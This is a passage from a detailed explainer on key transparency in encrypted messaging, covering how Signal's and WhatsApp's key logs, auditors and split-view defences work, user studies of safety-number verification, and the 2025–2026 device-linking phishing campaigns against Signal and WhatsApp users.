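Suppose the log has 50 entries, numbered 0 to 49. Alice registered in entry 20 and has never changed her key. Bob's phone finds her with a binary search, which roughly halves the remaining range at each step:

| Entry opened | Is Alice in that edition? | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Yes | Earlier |
| 15 | No | Later |
| 23 | Yes | Earlier |
| 19 | No | Later |
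| 21 | Yes | Earlier |
| 20 | Yes | Nowhere, since 19 didn't have her |

The search opens six of the 50 entries. Doubling the log adds one step, so searching a log with a billion entries takes about 30 steps.

An ordinary binary search would start in the middle, at entry 25. Once the log had grown to 60 entries it would start at 30, and a phone searching on Friday would open different entries from one that searched on Monday. McMillion and Linker avoid this by choosing the starting point for a log of n entries as follows:

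- start = 2^⌊log₂ n⌋ − 1

For any log of 32 to 63 entries, the search starts at entry 31. At 64 entries, it starts at entry 63 and then goes to 31 as before. Alice's and Bob's phones therefore open nearly the same entries even if they search weeks apart, so the server can't easily show Bob a false key in an edition that Alice's phone never opens.

If Alice has changed her key, Bob needs the latest version. His phone starts at entry 31 and moves only towards newer entries, so in a log of 50 it opens 31, 47 and 49. For each one, the server must prove which version of the key was the latest at that point. To show that it was version 6, the server proves that versions 0, 1 and 3 exist, that 7 doesn't, and that 5 and 6 do. It can't validly prove any other answer from the same edition.

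The check is weakest for very recent entries. Suppose the server puts a false key for Alice in entry 49, gives it to Bob, and drops it from the prefix tree in entry 50. If Alice's phone next checks when the log has 52 entries, it opens entries 31, 47 and 51, skips entry 49, and finds nothing wrong, even though the false key is still in the log's history.

### Three ways to run a log

McMillion's architecture draft, the companion to the protocol, describes three ways to deploy a log. They differ mainly in who deals with this weak point and whom users have to trust.

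Contact monitoring needs no outside organisation. If Bob's phone has relied on a very recent entry, it stores the key and checks the log again later. In the example above, it would open entry 51. If the false key is still there, Alice's phone will find it too, and if it has disappeared, Bob's phone will detect that. Bob's phone can stop checking once the key has appeared in a "distinguished" entry, one that every owner is supposed to check. The server can't choose these entries freely, because a fixed rule picks roughly one for each monitoring window, a period the operator sets in advance. With a window of one day, Alice's phone has about one such entry a day to check, however many entries the server adds.

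This arrangement works only if owners and their contacts all do their share of the checking. The app also has to check for split views, either by gossip or by anonymous queries. Apple's system comes closest to this mode because it has no outside auditor and its phones use gossip.

With third-party auditing, an outside organisation verifies every change to the log and signs the result. Under the draft protocol, an auditor must not approve the removal of a key that has never appeared in a distinguished entry. Alice's phone therefore has a chance to see every false key, and Bob's phone doesn't have to check back. But users have to trust that the auditor isn't colluding with the messaging company.

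With third-party management, the outside organisation stores and runs the log. The messaging company decides who may look up or change an entry, and signs new keys. Neither can deceive users without the other's help, provided that the messaging company also monitors the manager for split views. Users lose a good deal of privacy, because the manager generally learns everything the messaging company would know, including real phone numbers and how often people look them up. McMillion recommends third-party management for apps that can't reliably store data between sessions, such as web pages. Without stored data, an app can't detect when the log contradicts an earlier version, and McMillion and Linker say that such an app generally gains nothing from the protocol beyond checking signatures.

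An app's mode affects which of the three ways of finding a split view it uses. An auditor or manager signs only one history. In an app without an auditor or manager, phones can gossip, or Bob's phone can ask for the tree head twice, once under his account and once over an anonymous channel. If the server has shown a false history only to Bob, it will probably answer the anonymous request with the history that everyone else sees, and the two tree heads will conflict. An app with an auditor can also let cautious users run these checks, in case the auditor is helping the server.

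### Signal's three auditors

Signal uses third-party auditing, and its app requires signatures from Trail of Bits, Cloudflare and an auditor that Signal runs itself. Trail of Bits keeps its own copy of the map, updates it with every new entry, and periodically signs the tree head. Trail of Bits therefore checks the log before signing, whereas Cloudflare signs WhatsApp's epochs first and verifies them afterwards.

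Trail of Bits wrote its auditor from the specification instead of running the reference program that Signal publishes, so the two programs are less likely to share a mistake. The auditor is small, at about 1,500 lines according to its software catalogue page, Lib.rs' *signal-auditor* (2025). Nobody pays Trail of Bits for the work, which helps its independence but probably also makes it easier for the company to stop.

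If Signal is the attacker, the signature from its own auditor offers no protection. McMillion's draft allows several auditors to act together as long as a majority must sign, which here would mean two of three. If Signal required only two, an attacker who controlled both its server and its auditor could show Cloudflare one tree and Trail of Bits another. Signal's auditor would sign both, so each tree would have the required two signatures even though both outside auditors had acted honestly. Signal prevents this by requiring all three signatures.

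The drawback is that one auditor's outage could stop the whole feature. Signal reduces this risk by accepting signatures up to seven days old, but the allowance also helps an attacker. A split view could go like this:

1. All three auditors sign a tree head.
2. A hostile server creates a second history that continues from this point and contains a false key for Alice. It shows this history only to Bob.
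3. Bob's phone sees that the new history extends a tree head that the auditors signed recently, and accepts it. If Bob checks Alice's key, the check succeeds.
4. After seven days the signatures are too old. The auditors are following the other history, so they won't sign Bob's, and his app displays a warning.

Trail of Bits acknowledges this limit, saying that a fully malicious server can maintain a split view for at most a week before apps start to warn their users. Yen writes that the automatic checks together provide the same assurance as comparing safety numbers. That seems too generous, because comparing safety numbers would expose this attack on the first day, while a week's delay could let the attacker read many messages.

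The attack leaves evidence because Bob's phone stores the false history, but Bob loses that record if he reinstalls the app. McMillion therefore recommends that the permitted delay be much shorter than the usual time between such losses. Seven days is probably short enough, since most people keep a phone for years. But people also commonly reinstall an app in response to an unexplained fault, so the warning itself might lead Bob to destroy the evidence.

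Cloudflare now audits both Signal and WhatsApp. The Next Web describes this as a concentration of power, offset by Signal's other outside auditor, Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits does reduce the risk from a corrupt or compromised Cloudflare, but Signal and both auditors are American, so the worry about a single government applies here too.

### What the app checks on its own

The Signal app looks up its owner's phone number and username in the log and checks that the keys belong to the owner's devices. Yen says it does this regularly but doesn't give the interval. The app checks a contact's keys only when the user requests it, so Bob has to open Alice's profile, choose "View Safety Number" and tap "Verify automatically". The check takes a moment, whereas Bob and Alice previously had to compare a 60-digit number.

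Yen writes that Bob should look Alice up repeatedly, in case the server gave him a false key and has since restored the real one. The app leaves these repeat checks to him, and hardly anyone is likely to open that screen every few days.

Alice's phone might catch such a swap itself, since the IETF protocol numbers each version of a key, as WhatsApp's log does. Yen doesn't say whether Signal's self-check looks for an unexpected jump in the number. If it does, Signal's app doesn't have the gap that Fischer and colleagues found in WhatsApp's in 2025.

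Signal's automatic key verification is on by default, although sources differ on this. Trail of Bits gives instructions for enabling it under "Privacy" and "Advanced" in the settings. Yen, writing for Signal, says the app already checks its owner's entries, and she directs people who don't want to rely on Signal or the auditors to the same settings to disable it. Her instructions make sense only if the feature starts switched on. CyberInsider also says users can disable it. The default gives Signal an advantage over Apple's Contact Key Verification, which checks only the accounts of people who opt in, because everyone with a recent version of Signal gets owner monitoring even if they haven't heard of it.

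However, users may not recognise a warning when they get one. According to Trail of Bits, if the app can't verify the log or finds an unexpected key, the user sees a message that automatic key verification is "currently unavailable for your device". Users may see the same message when nothing is wrong. Signal's help page *What is Automatic Key Verification?* lists an incorrect date or time setting among the possible reasons the feature is unavailable, and says that a missing or changing status "does not indicate a compromised chat".

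This reassurance will nearly always be correct, because wrong clocks are much more common than attacks. But the reassurance that helps Signal avoid frightening people with false alarms also makes a real alarm easy to ignore, because the only visible sign of a key swap may look like a minor fault.

### Contacts that the app can't check

Bob's app can verify Alice's key automatically only if it has her current phone number. Signal hides users' numbers by default. Bob's app has Alice's number if he started the chat by searching for it, if she has made it visible to everyone, or if it is in his address book and she lets people find her by number. If they met through a username, automatic verification is unavailable, even though Alice's own phone checks the log entry for that username. People who hide their numbers therefore still have to compare safety numbers, and they probably include many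 of those with the most reason to fear an attack, such as journalists' sources.

A similar problem arises when Alice changes her phone number. The chat continues and her encryption key stays the same, but Bob's phone still has the old number, which no longer matches the log. His app can't distinguish this from interference by the server, so he has to ask Alice. The check also can't show whether someone has taken over Alice's account.

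McMillion's draft explains why names complicate any such log. Some names stay with an account permanently, as an email address does with an email provider. Others, such as usernames, can change, and people use them only to find the account at first. A log has to cover every link from the name Bob types to the key his phone uses. If an app logged keys only under internal account numbers, the server could answer Bob's search for "alice" with the number of an account the attacker controls. Every proof about that account would be valid, but Bob would be writing to the attacker. McMillion considers this equivalent to having no key transparency.

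### Phones as auditors

Yadav and colleagues gave the name KTACA to their 2022 design for auditing by phones. It grew out of two simpler ones.

In the simpler design closest to CONIKS, phones audit the server by sending the latest signed root to all their contacts in every epoch. If a phone receives two different roots for the same epoch, it has proof of misconduct and forwards it. Let δ be the longest time a message takes between a phone and the server, and D the number of steps from contact to contact between the two most distant users. Everyone online then has the proof within this time after the epoch starts:

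- 2(D + 1)δ

If δ is 0.2 seconds and D is 10, that is 4.4 seconds. The calculation assumes that phones respond immediately and that the contacts who are online form one connected network. The design also relies on some phones being online in two consecutive epochs, which is certain if more than half are online in each.

Once the server has swapped the keys, it can rewrite these messages, as it can any gossip sent inside the chat. Yadav and colleagues describe an attack in which the server does this in all of Bob's conversations. It shows Bob a root that contains his real key and everyone else a root that contains a false one, and Bob and his contacts all conclude that their roots match. To avoid discovery, the server has to keep this up indefinitely and extend it to anyone new who contacts Bob.

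The other simpler design uses anonymous queries to monitor keys. KTACA combines the two ideas, so that phones audit the log through anonymous queries instead of comparing roots with their contacts. The drawback is that only the victims of a split view receive proof of it, possibly after a delay, whereas exchanging roots spreads the proof to every user who is online.

In *Signal and Ready to MINGLE*, Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026) returned to gossip after companies had started to use outside auditors. They object that a handful of auditors can give in to pressure, be hacked or fail to check continuously. In *Consistency-or-Die*, Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues also consider the existing defenses against split views insufficient, and propose a new way of broadcasting data that guarantees everyone receives the same version.

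MINGLE attaches a summary of the log's state to some of the messages people already send. As in Apple's system, the phone adds the summary before encrypting the message. Each summary takes 119 bytes, so someone who sends 50 messages a day and attaches a summary to 5% of them would send about 300 extra bytes a day. Fasllija and colleagues built a prototype into Signal's Android app, using Signal's own log server software, without changing anything users see.

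They then simulated a network of 12,000 clients in which the server showed a split view to a chosen target. Evidence of the attack appeared within about five minutes, even though only 20% of clients took part and about 5% of messages carried gossip. Signal's current limit is seven days.

The comparison somewhat overstates MINGLE's advantage, because seven days is a guaranteed maximum and five minutes is a simulation result. MINGLE can't reveal a split view aimed only at Bob unless Bob's own phone takes part. If 20% of users took part at random, both people would be participants in only 4% of pairs. Bob also has to exchange messages with someone in a conversation the server isn't intercepting, and a person who writes to two friends a week would wait much longer than five minutes. Fasllija and colleagues acknowledge that MINGLE also won't immediately detect a split view that begins when a user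 first registers, although a later message from outside the false view can still expose it.

Even so, the result is a good reason to add gossip to Signal, since the overhead is tiny. Gossip couldn't replace the auditors on its own, because it shows that two phones have the same log but not that the log is well formed. Without auditors, Bob's phone would also have to check back on recent keys, as it does under contact monitoring.

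### A standard still in draft

In December 2026 the IETF's work consisted of two drafts, neither final. By June 2026, the working group's status page, IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)*, showed that the group had agreed on the architecture draft and listed it as waiting for a write-up, a step before wider review. This draft is due to be published as information, not as a binding standard, and its author was still revising it in November. The protocol draft, which specifies the messages and checks, is meant to become a standard. McMillion and Linker posted a new version on 2 November 2026, and the working group was still discussing it.

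A finished standard would remove one of the obstacles that Galicer and colleagues described, since an auditor could write one program for several services. This wouldn't happen immediately, because Signal's log follows a modified version of an older draft and WhatsApp's follows a different design.

McMillion's architecture draft also addresses a problem in WhatsApp's recovery plan, which allows WhatsApp to restart a corrupted log from scratch and so lose the record of any false key it once listed. Under the draft, a service that switches to a new log immediately must give every user the old log's final size and tree head, so that their phones can finish checking it. A service that switches gradually must keep the old log online until every phone has finished checking it, including phones that have been off for a long time.

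Another provision lets users send their contacts the proofs for their own log entries. Alice's phone asks the log for her entry and sends the answer to Bob inside an encrypted message, and Bob's phone verifies it without contacting the log. McMillion includes this for apps that hide the sender's identity from the server, because a lookup by Bob would reveal who had written to him. Alice's phone should also send the results of any later checks that Bob would otherwise have to make.

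Mathematical proof that the protocol works is at an early stage. In March, Linker (2026) reported in *Key Transparency Verification Update* that a master's student, Kwok Wai Lui, had verified a simplified search for the latest version of a key. The proof covers only phones that query the log in the same epoch. Linker planned to extend it to different epochs, which requires further proofs about monitoring and the fixed search order. Monitoring and the fixed search order protect Alice and Bob when they check on different days, as they usually will.

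## What users do when they are asked to verify keys

Most research on how people verify keys concerns the older method of comparing safety numbers or similar codes by hand. The research is still relevant to key logs, because people fall back on comparing codes when an automatic check fails or doesn't cover a contact, and anyone who gets a warning from a log has to work out what it means.

### Comparing codes by hand

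*When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (Schröder, Huber and colleagues, 2016) describes an early experiment at the University of Vienna. Each of 28 computer science students chatted on Signal with "Bob", a researcher in another room. Between two tasks, the researchers swapped the keys. Signal then stopped delivering messages and displayed a notice about Bob's new identity. In written instructions, the researchers asked the students to verify Bob and told them they could call him into the room.

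Only seven students compared the keys correctly, and eight never reached the screen that displays them. Of the 21 who failed, 13 believed they had succeeded. Six of those 13 thought they had verified Bob by accepting his new key, and four had met him or asked him questions. Meeting Bob doesn't expose this attack unless the two people compare keys, because the real Bob is at the other end of the conversation.

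Only seven of the 28 students compared keys, and all seven found that the keys didn't match. Three of them suspected an attack, but another three thought the app was broken.

These students knew more about computers than most people and had instructions to verify Bob. In a pilot with less explanation, none of six people from the researchers' own groups managed to compare keys. However, Signal was harder to use then. It displayed two long keys with no instructions for using them, and has since replaced them with a single safety number.

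In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) studied whether instruction helps users verify keys. They recruited 36 pairs of friends, most of them students, and had one friend in each pair send the other a credit card number over WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. The task instructions told both friends to make sure that they were really talking to each other and that nobody else could read their messages.

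The first 12 pairs, who received no further help, compared keys in 5 of 36 attempts (14%). Most relied on a friend's face or voice, or asked questions only the friend could answer. These methods can expose an impostor, but not an attacker who relays messages between the real friends.

The other 24 pairs first read six short slides. The slides explained that both friends need to see the same key, but not where to find it in the apps. The success rate rose to 79%, or 57 of 72 attempts:

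| App | Pairs that succeeded | Pairs that used a secure method |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 19 of 24 | At most 13 |
| Viber | 23 of 24 | 23 |
| Facebook Messenger | 15 of 24 | At most 8 |

The numbers in the last column are lower because many pairs sent the key through the chat they were trying to verify. Vaziripour and colleagues counted this as success but classed it as less secure, since a server that has swapped the keys can alter the message too. At most 44 of the 72 attempts (61%) involved a secure method, though the exact number is unclear because some pairs used several methods. Viber avoided the problem by displaying the key only during a call between the pair.

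Even after reading the slides, the pairs that succeeded took about 11 minutes on average, three to find the right screen and eight to finish. The paper also reported that people found the screen faster in Messenger than in WhatsApp, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to USENIX's *Errata Slip* (2017).

An earlier study by Herzberg and Leibowitz had similar results with 39 people from varied backgrounds. Yadav and colleagues give its initial success rate as 13%, and Vaziripour and colleagues report that about three-quarters succeeded after further instruction.

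App makers can't give every user a lesson, so *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2018) put the instruction into the app, adding prompts to Signal and simplifying the comparison. The study tested the new version on 30 pairs without training them. People found and completed the comparison faster, and Yadav and colleagues put the success rate at 90%. But many participants were still unsure what the comparison was for, so they may follow the steps correctly and still not know what to do if the numbers differ.

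Fischer and colleagues summarise a 2023 survey in which Alatawi and Saxena concluded that none of the apps they examined had a comparison procedure that was both effective and usable.

### When skipping the comparison makes sense

*Something isn't secure, but I'm not sure how that translates* (Wu, Gatrell and colleagues, 2019) questions the assumption that everyone should verify keys. In the experiment, pairs of people used Signal to arrange a lunch and then to discuss photos from an imaginary trip to Hawaii. The researchers simulated an attack between the two tasks. The chats contained nothing secret, so participants could reasonably decide that an eavesdropper didn't matter.

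Signal's standard warnings gave participants little basis for a decision. One participant thought the changed safety number was a good sign, assuming that Signal was refreshing its protection. Eleven participants flipped the switch that marks a contact as verified, and none of them understood what it did. Seven flipped it just to explore, which cleared the warning.

Wu and colleagues then rewrote the warnings. They called the comparison a "privacy check", explained that it required a phone call or a meeting, and added a "Not now" button. More people completed the check, and more of those who had seen it understood it:

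| Result | Standard Signal | Redesigned Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that completed the comparison | 5 of 45 | 6 of 15 |
| People who correctly explained its purpose | 4 of 25 | 8 of 16 |
| People who correctly explained a match | 7 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| People who correctly explained a mismatch | 7 of 25 | 9 of 16 |

In three more pairs using the redesigned app, one person wrongly told the other that the numbers matched, so those pairs never finished the comparison.

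People who skipped the check mostly said that the conversation wasn't sensitive or that the check was inconvenient. Wu and colleagues regard this as a legitimate choice, and argue that an app should explain the risk and the effort and then let people decide. Fischer and colleagues summarise the argument more strongly, saying that ordinary users can reasonably skip the check even if they understand the threat, because attacks are rare and comparing keys takes a lot of effort.

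A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let p be the chance of an attack in a given year, q the chance that comparing keys would stop it, L the loss it would otherwise cause, and c the cost of a year's comparisons. Comparing keys is worthwhile if:

- p × q × L > c

Suppose someone makes 30 comparisons a year at two minutes each, so c is one hour. Take q to be a quarter, the share of students in Vienna who compared keys correctly. If the chance of an attack is one in 100,000, comparing is worthwhile only if an attack would be at least as bad as losing 400,000 hours, or about 46 years. If the chance is one in 20, the threshold falls to 80 hours. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but they are surely much higher for a dissident than for a typical student.

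This is a good argument against pressing everyone to compare codes. But the people in the experiment may not have been making informed decisions, because even with the better warnings, half of those who answered couldn't correctly explain what the check was for. One participant planned to avoid the danger by switching to Facebook Messenger, which didn't encrypt chats end to end by default at the time. People also may not know which of their messages will turn out to be sensitive.

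The argument is much weaker against automatic checks. If a phone compares the log with its own keys in the background, c is close to zero and the user doesn't need to know how to compare codes. The main work left for the user is dealing with false alarms.

### People at special risk

Comparing keys may be well worth the effort for a whistleblower or a dissident. *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* (Häring, Grohs and colleagues, 2024) argues that such people need verification most. Attacking many users is likely to attract attention, but an attacker may accept the risk of being caught to reach one valuable target.

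Eighteen study participants each played a whistleblower in an authoritarian country who wanted to send secret files to journalists over Signal. Each participant received business cards for three journalists. One card was for checking a safety number and another for scanning a QR code. The third listed online accounts, for a method in which a contact proves control of a known account. Impostors answered in place of all three journalists, so the right decision was to send nothing. Participants could earn up to €9 on top of their €15 fee, but lost the whole bonus if they made one wrong decision.

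Seven of the 18 sent the files to at least one impostor. Four of them noticed that a check had failed but asked for confirmation in the same chat. The impostor sent three of these four the safety number that Signal was displaying for that conversation, so the numbers matched. The fourth accepted a postal address and part of the safety number as confirmation. Another of the seven had at first refused to contact anybody, which was safe, and sent the files to an impostor only after the researchers asked for another attempt.

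So imagining high stakes doesn't prevent people from making the basic mistake of checking a channel through that same channel. Häring and colleagues also made the task easier than it would be in real life. A red banner directed participants to the checks, and they could assume that the business cards were genuine. Fifteen of the 18 participants had never checked a contact's safety number in any app.

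However, the participants weren't real whistleblowers, who might prepare more carefully, get help from an expert or meet the journalist in person because their freedom is at stake. But stress might also make them worse at the task. Wu and colleagues call for research on dissidents and immigrants, whose risks differ from those of students.

One proposal, which Fischer and colleagues trace to a 2020 review of the research, would give people at high risk a mode that blocks messages until they have verified the contact. The mode would prevent people from forgetting the check, but someone could still unblock the chat with a number sent by the impostor. A QR code scanned in person is harder to misuse this way, but many sources can't meet a journalist. An automatic check would help with the comparison, but it can't show that an account belongs to the journalist whose name is on it.

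### Sixteen people try WhatsApp's automatic check

Fischer and colleagues' 2025 paper is the main study of how ordinary people react to a key log. They interviewed 16 WhatsApp users in Germany, aged 20 to 62, and excluded people who worked in or studied IT security. Half were friends or relatives of the researchers, or people recruited through them. The others responded to university mailing lists and flyers. All used WhatsApp on Android, which is still the only version with the check.

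The participants first answered questions about WhatsApp's security. All of them had heard of end-to-end encryption, and most could explain it, but many doubted that it stopped WhatsApp from reading their messages. Some cited Meta's reputation or past scandals. Others assumed that anyone determined enough could break any encryption.

The researchers then asked each participant to imagine meeting a good friend, Emma, who had a new phone number. Emma left her bag behind and later sent a WhatsApp message asking for the number of a credit card in the bag. The researchers instructed the participant to verify the encryption before replying and explained where in the app to do it. The app displayed a short animation and then the result. The researchers didn't explain key transparency beforehand, because people who come across the feature by themselves don't get an explanation.

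Most participants felt neither safer nor less safe than before. Some doubted that the check had done anything. One suspected the app was only pretending to calculate, and another found the check too fast to be convincing. A third wanted to enter a password or do something else to prove who they were. The paper's title comes from a participant who thought really strong encryption would require meeting in person.

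These people were wrong about how the check works, but their scepticism has some basis, since WhatsApp also writes the app that displays the result. One participant asked whether the check would succeed if somebody stole a SIM card and put it in another phone. It could succeed, because the log doesn't show who is holding the phone.

Some participants felt a little safer. One mentioned the green colour, the lock and seeing that something had worked. Another felt safer but still wouldn't have sent passwords or credit card numbers. Fischer and colleagues worry that a successful check could make people overconfident, since it doesn't protect against malware on the phone or a poorly secured backup.

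Others felt less safe. WhatsApp encrypts every chat from the start, but some of them thought that the check had switched encryption on, which would mean that WhatsApp had sent all their earlier messages unprotected. One participant wondered what other settings they had missed, since they hadn't known about such a useful feature.

This loss of confidence could lead users to switch to phone calls or email, which Fischer and colleagues point out are often less secure than WhatsApp. Several participants said they would use one of these for sensitive information, and some had already done so. A call can still be a sensible way to check whether a message really comes from Emma, and one participant would have called her for that reason.

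Participants also didn't know how often to repeat the check. It makes sense to repeat it after a contact's key changes, but WhatsApp only announces key changes to users who have turned on security notifications. Someone who hasn't could verify a contact once, feel safe and never learn of a later key substitution.

Fischer and colleagues make five recommendations:

1. WhatsApp should explain its motives and conduct as well as its technology, because users doubted the company's intentions more than its competence.
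2. The app should explain briefly what the check does, when to use it and why it matters.
3. The checks should run automatically, including checks of a user's key history, and warn people only about possible attacks.
4. The check's screen should link to the setting for security notifications.
5. Developers and researchers should find simple ways to explain what different channels protect against.

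The third recommendation would do the most good, because people would no longer have to remember the check or understand a successful one. They would still have to understand a failed one, and participants said they wouldn't know what to do about it. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the right advice isn't obvious, since leaving WhatsApp for email, for instance, could make things worse. The experiment didn't simulate a failed check, so it can't show how people would react to one.

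Sixteen interviews are enough to find common misunderstandings. A random sample of 16 users has an 81% chance of including at least one who holds a misconception shared by one user in ten, but only a 15% chance if one user in 100 shares it. The last four interviews produced no new themes, which suggests that the researchers had found most of the common reactions among people like those interviewed.

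The interviews can't show how common any reaction is. If exactly half of a random sample of 16 felt less safe, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. This sample wasn't random, and Fischer and colleagues think it was probably better educated and more familiar with technology than the general population. Attitudes to Meta and to privacy may also differ outside Germany. Because the researchers told people where to tap, the study can't show how many users would find the check by themselves.

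### Missing figures from the companies

The companies could fill some of these gaps with their own data. The most useful numbers would be how many people run a check, how many checks fail, and how many failures have an innocent cause. Fischer and colleagues give no such figures for WhatsApp, although a WhatsApp engineer answered their questions. Apple has published none for Contact Key Verification, and Signal doesn't state on its help page how often its check is unavailable for innocent reasons. Cloudflare's public dashboard doesn't cover what happens on users' phones.

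Without a false-alarm rate, no one can say how seriously a user should take a warning. Suppose a billion phones each run one automatic check a day, and one check in a million fails because of a bug or a wrong clock. That makes 1,000 false alarms a day. If an attacker also sets off ten real alarms a day, a user who sees a warning has about a 1% chance of being a victim. A company could reasonably tell users that the warning is probably harmless, but that advice would be dangerous for the ten people a day who are actually under attack.

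Outages could make this worse. Fischer and colleagues warn that if the outside service WhatsApp relies on became unavailable, all checks would fail at once. Automatic checks need a separate message for outages, so that people don't learn to associate a failed check with a temporary fault.

### The deterrence argument

Fischer and colleagues argue that verification is valuable even if almost nobody does it, because an operator who could be caught at any time has a reason to behave honestly. Easier checks increase the risk of getting caught. Yadav and colleagues likewise expect automatic detection to deter both outside attackers and a company that might otherwise cooperate with a government.

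The strength of the deterrent depends partly on what users do. An account's owner has to run a check in time, recognise the result as a sign of an attack and tell somebody who will take it seriously. If a false key stays in WhatsApp's directory for a week, a victim who opens the encryption page about once every 90 days has a 7.5% chance of checking in time. If a quarter of people who see a failure understand it, and half of those make it public, the chance of exposure is:

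- 0.075 × 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.9%

At that rate, attacking one person is worth the risk unless exposure would hurt the attacker more than about 100 times as much as the attack would help. With 20 victims, the chance of exposure rises to about 17%, and with 1,000, exposure is almost certain. These numbers are invented but not unreasonable.

Automatic checks of the key history could raise the first factor to nearly 1. The chance of exposing an attack on one person would then be about 12.5%, a large improvement. That chance would still be limited by how people respond to the warning, so better warnings could raise it further.

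The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't know who will check. But WhatsApp's server sees who requests a check, so a dishonest operator could attack only people who have never requested one. If every phone checked automatically, the requests would no longer reveal which users are careful.

Skipping verification also weakens deterrence. People with nothing to hide gain little from checking keys, but their checks help protect everyone else by making attacks riskier. If they all sensibly skip them, attackers can more easily identify and avoid the few people who still check. Automatic checks solve this problem too, because nobody has to spend time protecting strangers.

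### Has a log ever caught a substitution?

The published accounts of the WhatsApp, Apple and Signal logs describe no case in which a log exposed a real key substitution. In 2025, Fischer and colleagues knew of no public evidence that WhatsApp had attempted one. Signal's log has only been running since August 2026, so its record is too short to be much evidence.

Encrypted messaging has been attacked in practice. Yadav and colleagues cite IronChat, a messaging app on which Dutch police eavesdropped in 2018. Dutch news reports indicated that the police had probably replaced users' keys, which users could have discovered by comparing codes. Governments have also intercepted web traffic with false certificates. Yadav and colleagues mention Kazakhstan, where the government used its own certificate authority to intercept connections to sites including Facebook and Google.

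Certificate logs have helped outsiders find unauthorised certificates, such as the ones that Fina issued for Cloudflare's address. Outsiders are less likely to find a false key in a messaging log, because usually only the account's owner can recognise one. Even if key substitutions were as common as unauthorised certificates, fewer would be discovered.

There are several possible reasons why nobody has been caught swapping keys. The logs may have deterred attackers. Attackers may never have wanted to swap keys, because hacking a phone or obtaining an unencrypted backup was easier. Or somebody may have swapped keys without being caught, because the victim never checked or mistook the warning for a fault.

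With the invented numbers above, a campaign of 20 week-long attacks would have an 83% chance of going unexposed. An observer who initially thought such a campaign was as likely as no attacks at all would still put its probability at about 45% after hearing no reports of an attack. The lack of reports is much stronger evidence against a campaign with 1,000 victims, which would almost certainly have been exposed.

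Even evidence that no attacks took place after the logs were launched wouldn't show that the logs had prevented them, because there may have been no attacks before either. In 2019, four years before WhatsApp launched its log, Wu and colleagues told their participants that nobody had ever reported such an attack on Signal.

A company could learn more by testing its system on volunteers. It could swap their keys without telling them when, and count how many noticed the warning, understood it and reported it. The laboratory studies ran a similar test of manual key comparison, and most participants failed.

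## Device-linking scams and what a key log shows of them

No one has reported finding a key substitution through a messaging app's key log. But attackers have got into thousands of accounts without substituting keys, in some cases by abusing device linking. Signal and WhatsApp let people link a laptop, tablet or second phone to their account, usually by scanning a QR code with their main phone. In a device-linking scam, the attacker persuades the account's owner to link a device the attacker controls.

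### How the scam works

Black (2025), in *Signals of Trouble*, a report by Google's threat intelligence group, warned that several groups aligned with Russia were using this method against Signal users. In outline, it works like this:

1. The attacker contacts the target, posing as a friend, a colleague or the app's support staff.
2. The attacker sends a link or QR code that looks like something harmless, such as an invitation to a group chat. It is really a request to link a device.
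3. The target scans the code or follows the link, and approves the request.
4. The attacker's device joins the account and receives new messages at the same time as the owner's phone.

The phone keeps working normally. Black notes that no central, automated system monitors newly linked devices, so an attacker may go unnoticed for a long time.

The group that Google tracks as UNC5792 copied Signal's group-invitation pages and changed them to link a device instead. Another group, UNC4221, targeted Ukrainian soldiers with pages that imitated an app for guiding artillery. Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, helped troops at the front link the Signal accounts on captured phones to its own systems. Nobody had to deceive the owners of those phones, because the app accepts approval from whoever holds the unlocked phone.

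### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Black expected the method to spread beyond the war in Ukraine. In December 2025, *GhostPairing campaign abuses WhatsApp device linking to hijack accounts* (Paganini, 2025) described a WhatsApp version that the security company Gen Digital had first seen in Czechia. Victims got a message from a trusted contact, who claimed to have found a photo of them and included a link to a fake Facebook page. *'GhostPairing' scam turns WhatsApp linking into spy tool* (Watson, 2025) reported that the attackers persuaded victims to link the attackers' browser as an additional device.

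On 6 February 2026, Germany's domestic intelligence service and its federal cybersecurity office warned of attacks on politicians, military officers, diplomats and investigative journalists. Their notice, BfV and BSI's *Phishing über Messengerdienste* (2026), separates device linking from a full account takeover, in which the attacker registers the victim's account on another phone:

| | Linked device | Full takeover |
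|---|---|---|
| What the victim does | Scans a QR code | Reveals a PIN or a code sent by text message |
| Victim's own access | Continues | Ends |
| Earlier messages | Attacker gets the last 45 days | Attacker gets none |
| New messages | Attacker and victim both get them | Only the attacker gets them |
| First sign of trouble | Often none | The app stops working and shows that the phone has lost its registration |

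A linked device may expose a victim's complete message history, along with 45 days of media. *More linked devices are on the table (and the Android tablet)* (jlund, 2026) explained that the owner can choose to transfer both, when Signal extended linking to more phones and tablets in August 2026. A victim who thinks the new device is harmless might well agree.

Full takeover seems to have been the more common of the two in 2026. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD reported in *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026) that the attackers usually posed as a Signal support chatbot and asked for codes. Dutch government employees were among the victims. *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026) reported that the victims in Germany included a former vice-president of the foreign intelligence service. German media also named two government ministers and the president of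 the Bundestag, the federal parliament.

The published numbers cover both methods. Reuter's *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* (2026) reports that researchers at Amnesty International found more than 13,700 phone numbers of potential victims in the attackers' database in January. In March, the FBI and CISA reported in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) that attackers had entered thousands of accounts worldwide. The true number may be higher. The interior ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia assumed that many cases had gone unreported, according to the University of Münster's *Warning about attacks using messaging services* (2026).

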